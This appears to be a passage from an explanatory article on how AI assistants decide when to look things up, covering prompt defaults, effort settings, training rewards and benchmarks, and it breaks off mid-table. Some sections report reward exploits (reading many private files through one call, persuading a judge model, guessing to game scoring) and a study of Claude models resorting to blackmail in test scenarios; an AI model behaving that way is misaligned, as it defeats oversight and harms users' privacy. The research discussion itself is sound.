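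The published prompts leave out the descriptions of Claude's tools, which Willison considers arguably more important. He got a list of 23 tools by asking Claude. The omission matters because a tool's description can strongly affect when a model uses the tool, as the reminders under the records did in Zhang's time-travel stories.

### Why "if in doubt" goes wrong

Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* warns developers who build assistants on Claude that an instruction such as "If in doubt, use [tool]" causes too many tool calls. It recommends telling the model to use a tool when doing so would improve its understanding of the problem. It also suggests replacing "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when..." with "Use this tool when...".

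Anthropic gives the "if in doubt" warning for Claude Opus 4.6 and tells developers to test such advice before applying it to another model. Older models used their tools too rarely, so developers wrote forceful prompts to make them search more. The same prompts make a newer model search too much because it follows instructions more closely. Anthropic still recommends asking most Claude models to double-check their work, but says this makes Claude Opus 5 check too much, because it already does so on its own. A default therefore has to be retested whenever the model changes.

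In the same guide, Anthropic offers developers a block of instructions that seems to contradict its warning. Under these instructions, Claude must read any file the user mentions before answering a question about it, and must not speculate about code it hasn't opened. The only exception is when Claude is certain of the answer.

This instruction differs in that it specifies a source and a situation. A model can't know from training what is in a user's private code, so a guess is often wrong, and opening the file the user has named is quick and exposes nothing unexpected. "If in doubt" covers every question and every tool, including questions the model can answer and tools that expose a lot. For Priya's meeting, "read the calendar before giving the time of an appointment" would be a good rule for the same reasons.

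Anthropic also advises developers to explain their instructions, because Claude can generalise from the reason. An instruction never to use ellipses works better if it adds that software will read the answer aloud and can't pronounce them. Likewise, "Don't search the mail if the calendar has the answer" should be more useful if the developer adds "because the mail contains other people's private messages". A model that knows the reason may also avoid searching a shared folder of letters, which the instruction doesn't mention.

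An assistant may not follow even a well-explained instruction. Anthropic supplies a block of instructions that Claude should never send a payment itself, but warns that the block "guides Claude and doesn't enforce anything". Anthropic also tells developers to have a person approve each use of any tool that can move money.

### Effort settings

An effort setting lets a developer or user change how much a model investigates without rewriting the prompt. How much Claude thinks depends on both the effort level and the complexity of the question, so most models can still answer an easy question directly at high effort. Claude Fable 5.2, however, thinks before almost every reply at high effort and above. Anthropic found that at medium effort or above, telling it to answer without deliberating didn't stop it from thinking, so developers have to lower the setting instead.

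The setting influences how much work the model does but doesn't limit it. Anthropic provides a separate cap on the number of tokens a model may write, including its thinking, but the cap applies to a single request. When a developer's own software runs the tools, every round of the tool loop is a new request, so the cap limits how much the model writes in each round but not the number of rounds. A developer who wants no more than five lookups has to count them in software.

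The effort setting also can't target only useless lookups. Lowering it may remove useful ones too, and raising it may only add cost, as it did for o4-mini. Anthropic sensibly treats lower effort as a fallback for when Opus 4.6 is still too thorough after the developer has improved the prompt.

### Four forms of default

A developer could write the default in several ways. One assistant could follow fixed rules for each type of request, answering general-knowledge questions from memory, searching for current office-holders, reading the calendar for appointments and asking for details about anything medical. Another could be limited to two lookups. A third could look something up only when the expected improvement to the answer outweighs the drawbacks of the lookup. A fourth could let the user choose between "quick", which avoids lookups where possible, and "thorough", which checks every answer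 with two sources. The table shows what each might do with the four example requests.

| Request | Fixed rules | Budget of two | Weighing | User's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of Australia | Answers from memory | May make two needless searches | Answers from memory | "Thorough" makes two needless searches |
| Head of the phone's maker | Searches | Has enough lookups to check the device and search | May name Cook if it trusts its memory | "Quick" may name Cook |
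| Ibuprofen with other tablets | Asks which tablets | May search the web, then the mail | May find a reason to search the mail | Neither level supplies the names |
| Meeting with Priya | Reads the calendar | May use the spare lookup on the mail | May check the mail for a late change | "Thorough" also checks the mail |

The fixed rules look best partly because they were written for these four requests. They do worse when a request only resembles one of them. "Can I take ibuprofen on an empty stomach?" is medical, but an assistant can give a useful general answer without first asking for details. Rules also have to suit the model, since a very small model might need to search for the capital of Australia. The model also has to classify the request correctly, and the wording can cause errors, as it did with the models that Guo and colleagues tested.

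A budget limits the damage from a bad investigation but doesn't help an assistant decide what to look up. A calendar query and a search of the whole mailbox each count as one lookup. No single number suits every request. Comparing two plumbers' quotes takes two lookups, so an assistant with a budget of two couldn't finish if it hit one temporary error. Models may also treat the limit as a target, as the small models did when Zhang, Wan and colleagues showed them a countdown. A budget is more useful when it is set high enough that most requests never reach it.

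The weighing principle follows directly from the value of information, so it would be the best default for an assistant that could estimate everything correctly. The question about the phone shows its weakness. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −4 and a lookup deducts 0.05, a model that assigns 99.5% probability to Tim Cook calculates that even a flawless lookup would add only 0.025 to its expected score. That is less than the deduction, so the model doesn't search and gives the wrong name.

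The model's confidence is misleading here because it reflects how clearly the training data supports an answer, and the data ends before the change. A developer can estimate the missing part of the risk in advance:

chance that the fact has changed = 1 − (1 − h)ᵗ

h is the chance that this kind of fact changes in a year, and t is the number of years since the training data ended. Suppose companies have a 10% chance of changing their chief executive each year and the data is ten months old. The model's answer then has an 8.4% chance of being out of date. A flawless lookup gains 0.42 at the stakes above, and 0.09 even if a wrong answer loses only 0.1, so the assistant should search in both cases. If a country changes its capital once in 500 years on average, the chance is under 0.2% and the gain at the higher stakes is about 0.008, too little to justify a search.

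At those higher stakes, searching is worthwhile when a fact has more than about a 1.2% chance of changing in a year. A developer can turn this into a simple instruction to search for facts that often change, regardless of the model's confidence. The instruction will miss a few exceptions, such as the name of Kazakhstan's capital, which has changed twice since 2019.

A model could in theory work out many defaults from broader principles. OpenAI writes them down because it considers this impractical to do for every request and says it would make behaviour less predictable. Weighing each request also gives a model room to justify what it was going to do anyway, as the models in *OverAct* did with nearly every planned tool call.

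Letting users set the level of investigation helps because they often know the stakes when the assistant doesn't. For example, only the user may know that the meeting with Priya is a job interview. But users can't tell in advance how hard each question will be, and a setting chosen for one request may still apply weeks later, when they ask a simple question like what the capital of Australia is. The level works better as an instruction for a single request, such as "double-check this". A higher level also shouldn't give the assistant more access, because someone who wants a more careful answer hasn't necessarily agreed to a search of their messages.

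### An illustrative default

The following text combines the four forms because each can make up for weaknesses in the others. It is only an illustration, and nobody has tested it on a model.

> Answer from memory if you know the fact well and facts of that kind rarely change. If it may have changed since your training, or exists only in the user's own records, look it up, starting with the narrowest source the user has connected. Stop when a reliable source answers the question, and look further only if the result is missing, outdated or contradictory. If the request is still unclear, state your assumption and answer, but ask first if a wrong guess could do harm that is hard to undo. Don't spend money or change anything to find an answer unless the user has agreed. If the user wants a quicker answer or a more careful check, adjust how much you investigate within these limits.

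When asked for the capital of Australia, the assistant answers from memory. For the question about the phone, it searches even if it is sure the answer is Cook, because companies often change their chief executives, and it says it is assuming the phone is an iPhone. For the question about Priya's meeting, it reads only tomorrow's calendar entries.

The draft handles the ibuprofen question wrongly. The user has connected their mail, and an email from the pharmacy may list their tablets, so the assistant would search the mail. Another sentence would fix this: "If the user can easily tell you something that you would otherwise have to find in private messages, ask." The assistant would then ask what else the user takes. It could still read the plumbers' quotes, because a user who asks which was lower evidently doesn't remember. With this change, the assistant would handle the four requests with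 two lookups and one question.

Questions with no answer are harder to handle. A search for the winner of the 2030 World Cup finds none, and under the draft, a missing result is a reason to look further. The assistant should instead stop after several useless results and report what it checked, but Zhang, Wan and colleagues found that small models followed such an instruction poorly, while a limit enforced by software worked. The stopping limit should therefore be in the software, along with the restrictions on which accounts the assistant may open and whether it may change or buy anything. The written default can then cover what software can't easily check, such as whether a fact is likely to have changed.

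The default will also sometimes give the wrong time for a meeting. Suppose that 2% of meetings have moved without anyone updating the calendar, and that the user's mail always reveals the change. If a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one −4, checking the mail gains 0.10 on average. If the check also takes time worth 0.05 and the loss of privacy counts for another 0.20, the assistant shouldn't check. Checking is worthwhile only if a wrong time would do more than about 11.5 units of harm, as it might for a job interview. The assistant usually can't tell how important a meeting is, but it can answer "Ten o'clock, according to your calendar", so that a user with an interview knows what it checked and can ask it to look in the mail too.

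## How can a model be trained to investigate the right amount?

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, software gives each attempt a score called the reward, and training makes the kinds of attempt that score well more likely. This gives the model no incentive to use less of anything the reward doesn't measure.

If training rewards only correct answers, it gives a model no reason to avoid unnecessary searches. An assistant that looks up the capital of Australia gets the same reward as one that answers from memory, and a search that helps once in ten thousand questions still raises the average reward. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B this way on maths problems, with a Python interpreter as its tool. Its average number of calls on competition problems rose from 2.2 to 6.8. Its accuracy also rose a lot, so the extra calls weren't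 all wasted, but a later version did almost as well with a third as many calls.

Rewarding tool calls directly is worse. *One Policy Is Enough* (2026), a study of chemistry tools, tested a reward for making every required call, with no penalty for extra ones. The model averaged 18 calls per question when about three were needed, and in 97% of attempts it reached its limit without answering.

### A fixed price per call

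The obvious remedy is to deduct a fixed amount from the reward for each tool call. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and three searches raise accuracy from 60% to 85%, which adds 0.25 to the expected reward. At 0.1 per call, the deductions total 0.30, so the model learns not to search. At 0.05 per call, they total 0.15, so it learns to search. Searching raises the expected reward only if the deduction is below about 0.083 per call.

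If avoiding a search really is worth a tenth as much as a right answer, the model should skip these three, and a flat penalty correctly teaches it to. But training shapes habits across many questions at once. Suppose the three searches raise the chance of a right answer by 25 percentage points on half the questions and don't help on the rest, and the model can't yet tell which. Searching every time then gains 0.125 on average but loses 0.15 in penalties, so even the lower penalty teaches the model to stop searching altogether. A model that still writes poor queries might likewise stop searching before it learns to write better ones.

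Zeng and colleagues continued training the models that had learned to overuse the tool, deducting 0.05 per call from correct answers only. Calls fell from 5.1 to 1.7 per problem for the 7B model and from 2.8 to 1.1 for a 32B one. Average accuracy fell by about one point for the smaller model and rose by slightly less than one for the larger. On easy school problems, the 7B model went from 2.2 calls per problem to 0.3 with no loss of accuracy. On the 2024 competition problems, its accuracy fell from 40% to 36%, so a penalty that removes only unnecessary calls on easy problems may remove some useful calls on hard ones.

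### Rewarding economy only when the answer is right

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Acting Less is Reasoning More*, multiplied the two goals instead of adding them. Their method is called OTC, for "optimal tool calls". In its simpler version,

reward = correct × cos(πm ÷ (2m + c))

"Correct" is 1 or 0, m is the number of calls, and c is a constant that Wang and colleagues set to the maximum number of calls allowed, which was four for search. A wrong answer gets no reward, however few calls the model makes. They also tried adding the terms, but found that the model could then increase its reward by making fewer calls, even when its answer was wrong.

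With multiplication, developers still have to choose how heavily to penalize investigation. The table applies the formula to a question that the model answers correctly from memory 60% of the time.

| Calls | Reward for a right answer | Accuracy needed to beat memory |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | |
| 1 | 0.87 | 69% |
| 2 | 0.71 | 85% |
| 3 | 0.59 | Impossible |
| 4 | 0.50 | Impossible |

In the earlier example, three searches would earn a reward of 0.85 × 0.59, or 0.50, which is less than the 0.60 for answering from memory. Even if three searches made the answer certain, the reward would only be 0.59. The formula favours searching much more strongly when memory is poor, because there is less reward to lose.

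OTC's second version is better suited to questions that need several calls. It records n, the fewest calls in any correct attempt so far, and when n is above zero it replaces the cosine with sin(πm ÷ (m + n)). If n is two, a correct attempt with two searches gets the full reward and one with four gets 0.87.

Wang and colleagues trained small Qwen models on two sets of factual questions. With the simpler version of their training method, the 7B model's searches on Natural Questions fell 68%, from 3.28 to 1.04 per question, while accuracy barely changed (44.9% to 44.6%). A comparable model trained without search got 27% right, so a single search was still well worth making. The 3B model's accuracy fell more, from 40.3% to 35.5%, but improved with the second version. The researchers also instructed the models to call tools only when necessary, which may explain part of the reduction in searches.

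*AdaTIR* (2026) found OTC too blunt when comparing it, on a 1.5B model, with a reward that accounts for a question's difficulty. OTC's accuracy fell by 14.2% in one case, while the difficulty-based reward gained 6.6 points on the 2024 competition problems with 44% fewer calls.

*Act Wisely* (Yan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) explains why a small penalty can also fail. A common form of reinforcement learning has the model attempt each question several times, compares each attempt's reward with the group's average, and divides the difference by the spread of the group's rewards. When some answers are right and others wrong, correctness causes most of that spread, so a small deduction for tool calls has little effect. A larger deduction has more effect but discourages useful calls.

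The HDPO method makes two comparisons. One ranks all the attempts by correctness, and the other ranks only the correct ones by economy, scoring each 1 ÷ (calls + 1). Three correct attempts that made zero, one and three calls would score 1, 0.5 and 0.25, so training favours the first. Economy doesn't count when fewer than two attempts are correct, so the model mostly learns to answer correctly before it learns to make fewer calls.

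Yan and colleagues trained an 8B model to answer questions about images, using about 5,000 prompts. In their main example, the model used tools on 98% of questions after ordinary training and 2% after HDPO. Accuracy on V\* Bench, a test of fine visual detail, was 88.7% with no weight on limiting tool use, 91.1% with a weight of 0.15, and 87.4% with 0.20, so the useful range is evidently narrow. A 2% rate makes sense only because the image usually contains the answer, and an assistant asked about a calendar it hasn't read should use a tool every time.

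### Charging only for unneeded calls

To charge only for waste, training has to find out whether the model could have managed without the tool. Ordinary training seldom reveals this, because a model that always searches never shows what it knows. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Act*, therefore disabled the tools in at least two of every 16 attempts at a question. Their method, EAPO, then uses this reward:

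reward = correct × [d + (1 − d) × e]

On factual questions, "correct" can be a partial score instead of 1 or 0. The question's difficulty, d, is the share of attempts that were wrong. The efficiency score, e, starts at 1 and shrinks with each call beyond the fewest that any correct attempt needed. If extra calls have halved e, a correct answer scores 0.56 on an easy question that 14 of 16 attempts got right and 0.94 on a hard one that only two got right, so the model can explore hard questions with a smaller penalty.

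Three small models trained with EAPO made 18–25% fewer calls than with ordinary reinforcement learning, and their average scores were 7–10% higher. For Qwen2.5-7B, the entire reduction came from knowledge questions, where calls fell from 2.87 to 2.08, while calls on maths problems stayed at about one. EAPO also gives extra weight to words in correct answers that the model was unsure of, so the higher scores can't be attributed to the penalty alone.

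Several other methods from 2026 adjust where the charge begins:

- *Learning to Persist in Visual Search* (2026) makes the first call free, charges for later ones, and adds a penalty for zooming in on nearly the same part of an image again.
- *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) charges only for calls beyond a budget based on how many the task requires. When a request needs no tool, the model gets full reward for making no calls and nothing otherwise.
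- *ToolVision* (2026) encourages tool use only on questions that this particular model struggled to answer unaided. It warns that rewarding correctness alone can also make a model abandon tools before learning to use them.

Long research needs the opposite incentive. *LexiHorizon* (2026) gives a bonus of 0.005 per call, capped at 0.15 and multiplied by the answer's score, because its agent may have to try many search terms before one works. A developer training one assistant for both kinds of task would have to leave out this bonus for simple requests, such as questions about opening hours.

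A reward can also judge each call separately. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied why trained agents search when they don't need to. They trained agents on 500 factual questions and 500 maths problems, and attached a meaningless label to all the factual ones. One label they tried looked like a reference to a web index. When they added that label to school maths problems, the agent searched the web for 40.1% of them, compared with 0.9% without it. The agent had partly learned to react to the label instead of the question, much as the models in Guo and colleagues' study reacted to phrases about time.

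Labels that hinted at computer code didn't cause a similar rise in use of the Python tool. The agent had made little progress on the maths problems, and the researchers suspect that such shortcuts form only for tools the model has learned to use well. If so, a more capable assistant may be more prone to them.

Yang and colleagues then had a small model, GPT-5 Nano, judge whether each call was necessary, and deducted 0.5 for each unnecessary one. Searches on the labelled maths problems fell to 0.2%, and accuracy on them rose from 83.0% to 92.8%. The judge counted a call as unnecessary if a competent model could have answered without the tool. This standard works for web searches about arithmetic, but a small assistant might need to look up a fact that the judge classes as common knowledge.

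### Marking what the model already knows

Models can also learn from worked examples. *SMART* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2025) introduces more than 3,000 questions that mix things models handle well with things they don't. Some combine simple and difficult maths, some combine stable and fast-changing facts, and others are requests that leave out what the user wants.

GPT-4o split each question into steps and marked whether each step needed a tool, guided by the original data. For steps that did, software ran the code, searched the web or asked a simulated user. GPT-4o then added a sentence to every step explaining why the model's own knowledge was or wasn't enough. People checked 5% of the output at each stage and approved over 95% of what they checked. The researchers trained five Llama and Mistral models, from 7B to 70B parameters, to continue these worked examples.

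Tool use fell by 24% on average, and scores rose by 37% relative to the best alternative for each model. On questions about changing facts, Llama-3.1-8B went from 2.05 calls per question to 1.05, and its accuracy rose from 56% to 67%. Training also taught some models to make more calls. On incomplete requests, Mistral Nemo went from 1.80 calls to 3.34, mostly by asking the user, and recovered 78% of the most important missing details instead of 31%. A single penalty on calls would have discouraged those extra questions. However, Mistral Small's maths accuracy fell from 76% to 70%.

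The training also helped on unfamiliar questions. On a test of new and obscure facts, Mistral-7B's calls fell from 6.46 to 0.99, and its accuracy rose from 10% to 26%.

One weakness is that all five models learned from the same marks, although a 70B model knows things that a 7B model doesn't. Zeng and colleagues addressed this by having each model answer every training question 1,024 times without tools. They then trained the model on pairs of its own attempts, teaching it to prefer the attempt with few tool calls over the one with many. This cut calls by 23% for Qwen3-8B and by 83% for a 32B model that had learned to overuse its tool, and accuracy rose slightly for both.

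Marks also go out of date. Qian and colleagues illustrate the idea behind SMART with someone who recalls Tim Cook's role at Apple from memory, because it changes slowly, but searches for the company's latest chip. Cook's role changed in September 2026, so recalling it from memory can now give the wrong answer. Marks can also become wrong when a better model no longer needs the tools they call for. Yan and colleagues removed examples of tool use that their starting model could solve without tools in all eight attempts, because training on them would have taught it to make unnecessary calls.

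### Pairs that differ in one piece of information

SMART focuses on whether to use a tool, while CaRT (Liu and colleagues) trains a model to detect when it has gathered enough information. CaRT's main training data came from simulated doctor-patient conversations covering 1,233 diagnosis problems. After each question and answer, a separate model, Llama-3.1-8B, tried to diagnose the patient, which showed how useful the information was so far.

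The researchers looked for points where one answer raised the success rate by at least 50%. They labelled the conversation up to that point "stop". Then they replaced only the last question and answer with a less useful pair, so that success fell below 30%, and labelled that version "continue". The two conversations are equally long and almost identical, so the model can't tell them apart by length or tone. GPT-4o wrote a reason for each decision, and the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on the results.

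A model trained on ordinary examples became more likely to stop as a conversation grew longer, regardless of what the patient had said, much like the small models that waited for the last step of a countdown. The models trained on pairs became much more likely to stop just after the decisive answer. On new cases, CaRT diagnosed more accurately than a rule that always stopped after CaRT's average number of questions. On skin diseases, which CaRT hadn't trained on, its advantage over that rule was smaller, but the untrained model and the one trained on ordinary examples both did worse than the rule.

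CaRT also helped a model decide when to stop thinking. Liu and colleagues used 2,000 maths problems to compare the success of answering at various points with that of continuing to think. The trained model scored higher on the 2025 competition problems while writing less. Further reinforcement learning made conversations and reasoning longer, and it did not improve accuracy on maths.

A developer could build similar pairs for everyday requests. In one version, the calendar shows a single meeting with Priya tomorrow at ten, and the assistant should answer. In the other, the entry adds "time to be confirmed by email", and the assistant should look further. For questions without an answer, one version might include a search that fails because of a temporary error, and the assistant should retry. In the other, an official page says that the event hasn't taken place, and the assistant should answer.

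### What a call count leaves out

Most of these methods measure how much a model investigates by counting calls. Wang and colleagues chose the count for its simplicity, and it is a fair measure of waiting time when calls run one after another. But, as with a budget of lookups, a calendar query counts the same as a search of the whole mailbox. Counting calls can even favour searching the whole mailbox, because one broad search uses fewer calls than three narrow ones. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, one of their models saved calls by writing queries that contained more information. With a user's private request, such a query could send more personal details to a search company.

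Multiplying by correctness creates another problem for privacy. A wrong answer earns zero whether or not the assistant has opened the mail, so an assistant that has found nothing loses nothing by opening it. The harm to the user is the same either way. A charge for private data therefore has to apply to wrong answers too:

reward = correct × economy − price of the private data read unnecessarily

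Suppose the penalty for an unneeded mailbox search is 0.20. If the calendar gives the right time in 98% of cases, searching the mail as well could add at most 0.02 to the expected reward, so the model learns to leave the mailbox closed. The penalty should apply only to unnecessary reads. If every private read were penalized, the model might learn to guess instead of opening the calendar, which is how Wang and colleagues' additive reward went wrong. Training can use invented mailboxes in which the developer knows which entries each task requires, as the privacy benchmarks already do. Training could penalize unnecessary access in the same way. Training on ToolPrivBench has already reduced the use of unnecessarily powerful tools by rewarding models for finishing with ordinary ones.

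A model could still exploit such a reward. If the penalty is per call, the model can write one short program that reads a thousand files. If the penalty covers only the mailbox, the model can read the same messages through notifications or screenshots. Software should therefore apply the penalty to all data that reaches the model, by any route. If a judge model is used, the agent may learn to write requests that look necessary. Yang and colleagues' judge receives the question, the type of tool and the input but not the agent's reasoning, so the agent has less opportunity to persuade it.

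Guessing is a more ordinary way to exploit these rewards. OTC and HDPO score answers as right or wrong, so "I don't know" earns no more than an error unless it counts as right. A guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.20 on average, and penalizing searches makes guessing even more attractive. Deducting 4 for a wrong answer, as in the earlier worked example, would fix this as long as the deduction isn't multiplied by the economy term. If four calls halve the score, they would turn −4 into −2, and a model that expected to be wrong could lose fewer points by searching more.

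These rewards also depend on whether a model's memory is correct at the time of training. In spring 2026, a model could have named Apple's chief executive correctly from memory in every attempt, so training would have taught it not to search. After 1 September, answering from memory gives the wrong name. For facts that may change, developers could set some training questions at a later date and have the search tool return an updated answer, so that a model relying on memory gets them wrong. Otherwise, training a model to skip unneeded searches may also teach it to skip the ones it needs to stay up to date.

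### Reasons or examples?

SMART and CaRT both train models on written reasons as well as correct decisions. Liu and colleagues found that the paired conversations brought the largest improvement and the reasons added a smaller but consistent one.

A closer test gave mixed results. Models had to decide whether a conversation contained enough information to stop, and half the conversations had been altered so that they didn't. The untrained model was right 57% of the time, the one trained on pairs alone 85%, and the one trained on pairs with reasons only 66%. The researchers then trained a simple classifier on each model's internal states and tested it on new conversations. The classifier was most accurate for the model trained with reasons, at 77% against 65%. Liu and colleagues interpret this as a sign that reasons help a model generalise, while pairs alone may make its final decision fit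 familiar cases too closely. The classifier was tested on only about 30 conversations, so the difference could be chance.

The best evidence that it helps to include reasons in training examples comes from a different problem. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from taking unethical actions, such as blackmail, in invented scenarios where those actions would serve its goal. Training on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well reduced the rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also discussed its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%.

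The researchers then trained the model on conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave careful advice. These conversations looked much less like the test, but they reduced misconduct as much as a set of test-like scenarios 28 times larger. The resulting model also behaved better in a broader set of tests. The quality of the explanations mattered a great deal. The misconduct rate was 19% when the researchers skipped a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution.

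Deciding whether to search the mail is partly a skill, unlike refusing to blackmail someone. Explaining why unnecessary searches are wasteful won't teach a model whether it can give a footballer's goal tally correctly without searching. To learn that, it needs feedback on what it gets right, as in EAPO or Zeng and colleagues' paired attempts. Reasons are more promising for privacy and access, where developers can't list every source in advance. A developer could test this by training two models on examples that involve only calendars and mail, one with the correct choices alone and the other with the same choices and reasons for them, and then giving both access to a shared folder of letters.

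## How can the right amount of investigation be measured?

A log of an assistant's tool calls shows what it looked up, but not whether it needed to. Suppose an assistant searches the web for a footballer's goal tally and gives the right number. The search was necessary only if the assistant would have got the number wrong from memory. The log looks the same either way, so a tester has to find out what the assistant would have answered without the search.

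### With and without tools

The obvious method is to run the same request with and without tools, as Wu and colleagues did. Each version needs more than one run because models answer partly at random. If a model answers a question correctly half the time with or without searching, a single pair of runs will still make the search look helpful a quarter of the time and harmful another quarter.

*Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested four small models on each question ten times without tools, and counted a tool as needed if a model got any of the ten wrong. This standard is strict, because a model that is right 95% of the time has only a 60% chance of getting all ten right. That may be sensible for a question about medicines but excessive for one about old films, so choosing the number of runs involves a judgement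 about the stakes.

Their method shows whether a model needs help, but not whether the tool provides it. To test that, the tester also has to repeat the runs with tools. Even ten runs with tools and ten without are weak evidence about a single question. If the tool makes no difference and the model is right half the time, the two success rates will still differ by 20 percentage points or more by chance in about half of all comparisons. Averages over many similar questions are much more reliable.

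An overall accuracy score can almost completely hide the effect of tools. *$R^2$* (2026), a study of models that use tools to examine images, sorted test questions by whether tools helped or harmed. Tools helped on at most 12.44% of the questions in any benchmark, so a model could become much better at using them with little change in its overall score.

Switching the tools off removes the process of calling them as well as the information they return. In *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) added a dummy tool that always replied "no information". On questions about tables and mathematics, most of their six models did worse with real tools than when they reasoned without any. The dummy tool lowered accuracy by similar amounts, so the process of calling tools probably caused much of the drop.

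The wording of a request can also affect whether a model uses a tool. When asked to count the heavy atoms in a molecule, Qwen3-8B called the right tool and answered correctly under four wordings, but under a fifth it counted without the tool and got the answer wrong. On the molecule questions, the accuracy gap between two models typically varied by 17 percentage points across the five wordings when the models decided whether to call the tool, but by only two when the researchers put the tool's result in the prompt. A careful test therefore needs several wordings, as well as a dummy tool. It should also save the search results so that a changed web page isn't mistaken for a change in the model.

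### Lookups that only confirm

*With Tools or Because of Tools?* (Guo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that has to say what a glove in a photograph is made of. It writes a short program that displays the same photograph again, without enlarging or cropping it, and then answers. A model without tools answers correctly on its first try.

The researchers studied two such agents, DeepEyesV2 and Thyme. They compared each one with two tool-free alternatives, the same agent with its tools disabled and a separately trained model. Of the problems that DeepEyesV2 solved with tools, 93% were also solved by at least one alternative. For Thyme, the figure was 96%. Because these figures include problems that only the separately trained model solved, they somewhat overstate what the agents could have done without tools.

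Some lookups are worthwhile even though they only confirm an answer the assistant already had. In August 2026, a search for Apple's chief executive would only have confirmed Tim Cook, so it would look unneeded in a comparison of answers with and without tools, but the assistant couldn't have known beforehand that the name was still right. Displaying an unchanged photograph, however, can't reveal anything new.

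A lookup is unneeded only if it could not have improved the answer, so a tester should judge lookups across a group of similar questions. Suppose the answers to 8 of 100 questions about chief executives have changed since the model's training. Under the scoring in the earlier example (1 point for a right answer, −4 for a wrong one and −0.05 per lookup), searching for all 100 loses 5 points for lookups and gains 40 from corrected answers. The policy is worthwhile even though 92 of the searches only confirm what the model remembered. If the test contains no changed answers, the same policy will look wasteful.

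### Two error rates

Once the tester has decided which requests needed a lookup, two rates describe the assistant's mistakes:

unneeded-lookup rate = requests looked up without need ÷ all requests that needed no lookup

missed-lookup rate = requests not looked up despite a need ÷ all requests that needed a lookup

Suppose 40 of 100 requests need a lookup. Assistant A does a lookup for all 100. Assistant B does one for 50, including 35 of the 40 that need it.

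| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Unneeded lookups | 60 | 15 |
| Missed lookups | 0 | 5 |
| Unneeded-lookup rate | 100% | 25% |
| Missed-lookup rate | 0% | 12.5% |

B skipped the lookup for 50 requests, of which 5 needed one and 45 did not. Skipping them was therefore better than looking up all 50 only if a missed lookup is less than nine times as bad as an unneeded one.

At the stakes used above, a miss that leaves a wrong answer uncorrected loses 5, minus the 0.05 saved by not looking. That is 99 times the loss from an unneeded lookup, so A is better. If the questions are instead idle ones, where a wrong answer loses only 0.1, and each lookup means searching the user's mail, which adds a 0.20 penalty for lost privacy, then a miss loses only 3.4 times as much as an unneeded lookup. B is now better, even though neither assistant's behavior has changed.

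The comparison also depends on how many requests need a lookup. If only 10 in 100 did and both assistants kept their error rates, B would be better unless a miss was more than 54 times as bad as an unneeded lookup. An assistant that does better on a test where half the questions need a lookup may therefore do worse in everyday use.

Any single score that ranks A and B depends on a judgement of how bad each kind of error is, even if nobody states that judgement. Accuracy alone favours A, while a count of lookups favours B. The F1 score, a standard way of combining two measures, also favours B, by 0.78 to 0.57, however serious a miss is.

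Adding up the errors can also make very different models look alike. The next table applies the two rates to the counts that Cheng and colleagues published. The models had a calculator for the arithmetic and a search tool for TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions.

| Model and task | Unneeded-lookup rate | Missed-lookup rate | Wrong decisions overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, arithmetic | 45% | 24% | 42% |
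| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 14% | 74% | 38% |
| Qwen3-8B, TruthfulQA | 18% | 68% | 31% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | 21% | 57% | 31% |

On arithmetic, the two models make a similar number of wrong decisions, but Qwen3-8B mostly uses the calculator when it doesn't need to, while Llama-3.1-8B mostly fails to use it when it should. On factual questions, Qwen3-8B mostly fails to use a tool when it should. A developer who saw only the last column wouldn't know whether to encourage or discourage tool use.

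### What existing tests measure

ToolFailBench, which Soni (2026), in *ToolFailBench*, introduced in July, comes closest to reporting the two rates separately. It has 1,000 short tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. A tool is necessary for 750 of them, and the other 250 are controls that a model should answer directly. The tools return invented values that differ from what a model might remember, so the answer shows whether the model used the result. The test distinguishes four failures:

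- The model skips a tool it needs.
- It calls the tool but ignores the result.
- It calls the tool but adds invented details to the result.
- It calls a tool on a control task.

A set of fixed rules and two language models each label every response, and the response gets the majority label. The table shows five of the 19 models. "Clean use" means the model called the tool and used the result faithfully.

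| Model | Clean use | Skipped | Ignored | Invented | Unneeded calls on controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 86.3% | 11.8% | 1.7% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3% | 15.6% | 4.4% | 0.7% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 79.0% | 18.6% | 2.0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.6% | 24.2% | 11.2% | 2.0% | 77.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.3% | 20.6% | 30.4% | 1.6% | 98.4% |

Every model except the two Llama models made an unneeded tool call on fewer than 2% of the controls. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the evidence that models often search needlessly, because Soni's prompt specifies when to call a tool and when to answer directly. The test therefore measures how well a model follows a stated rule more than how well it decides without one. The test is also designed so that the need for a tool is the same for every model, whereas in ordinary use it depends on what each model can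 answer unaided.

The separate category for ignored results is useful because a lookup doesn't help if the model doesn't use what it finds. How much of the results the model reads also matters, and a count of searches doesn't measure this. In *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026), the share of answers given without opening a page ranged from 2.6% to 76.0% across models that received the same search results. Answers based only on the short extracts in the search results were out of date 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% for answers that drew on the pages themselves.

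*HotelQuEST* (Hadad, Iskander and colleagues, 2026) measures quality against cost. For the study, 22 people wrote 214 hotel searches, from "Hotel with a gym in Berlin" to long lists of vague wishes. When a request was vague, its writer also explained what they had meant, and only the model that graded the answers saw the explanation. The costs in the table are for the whole set of searches.

| System | Accuracy (1 to 5) | Cost | Median wait |
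|---|---|---|---|
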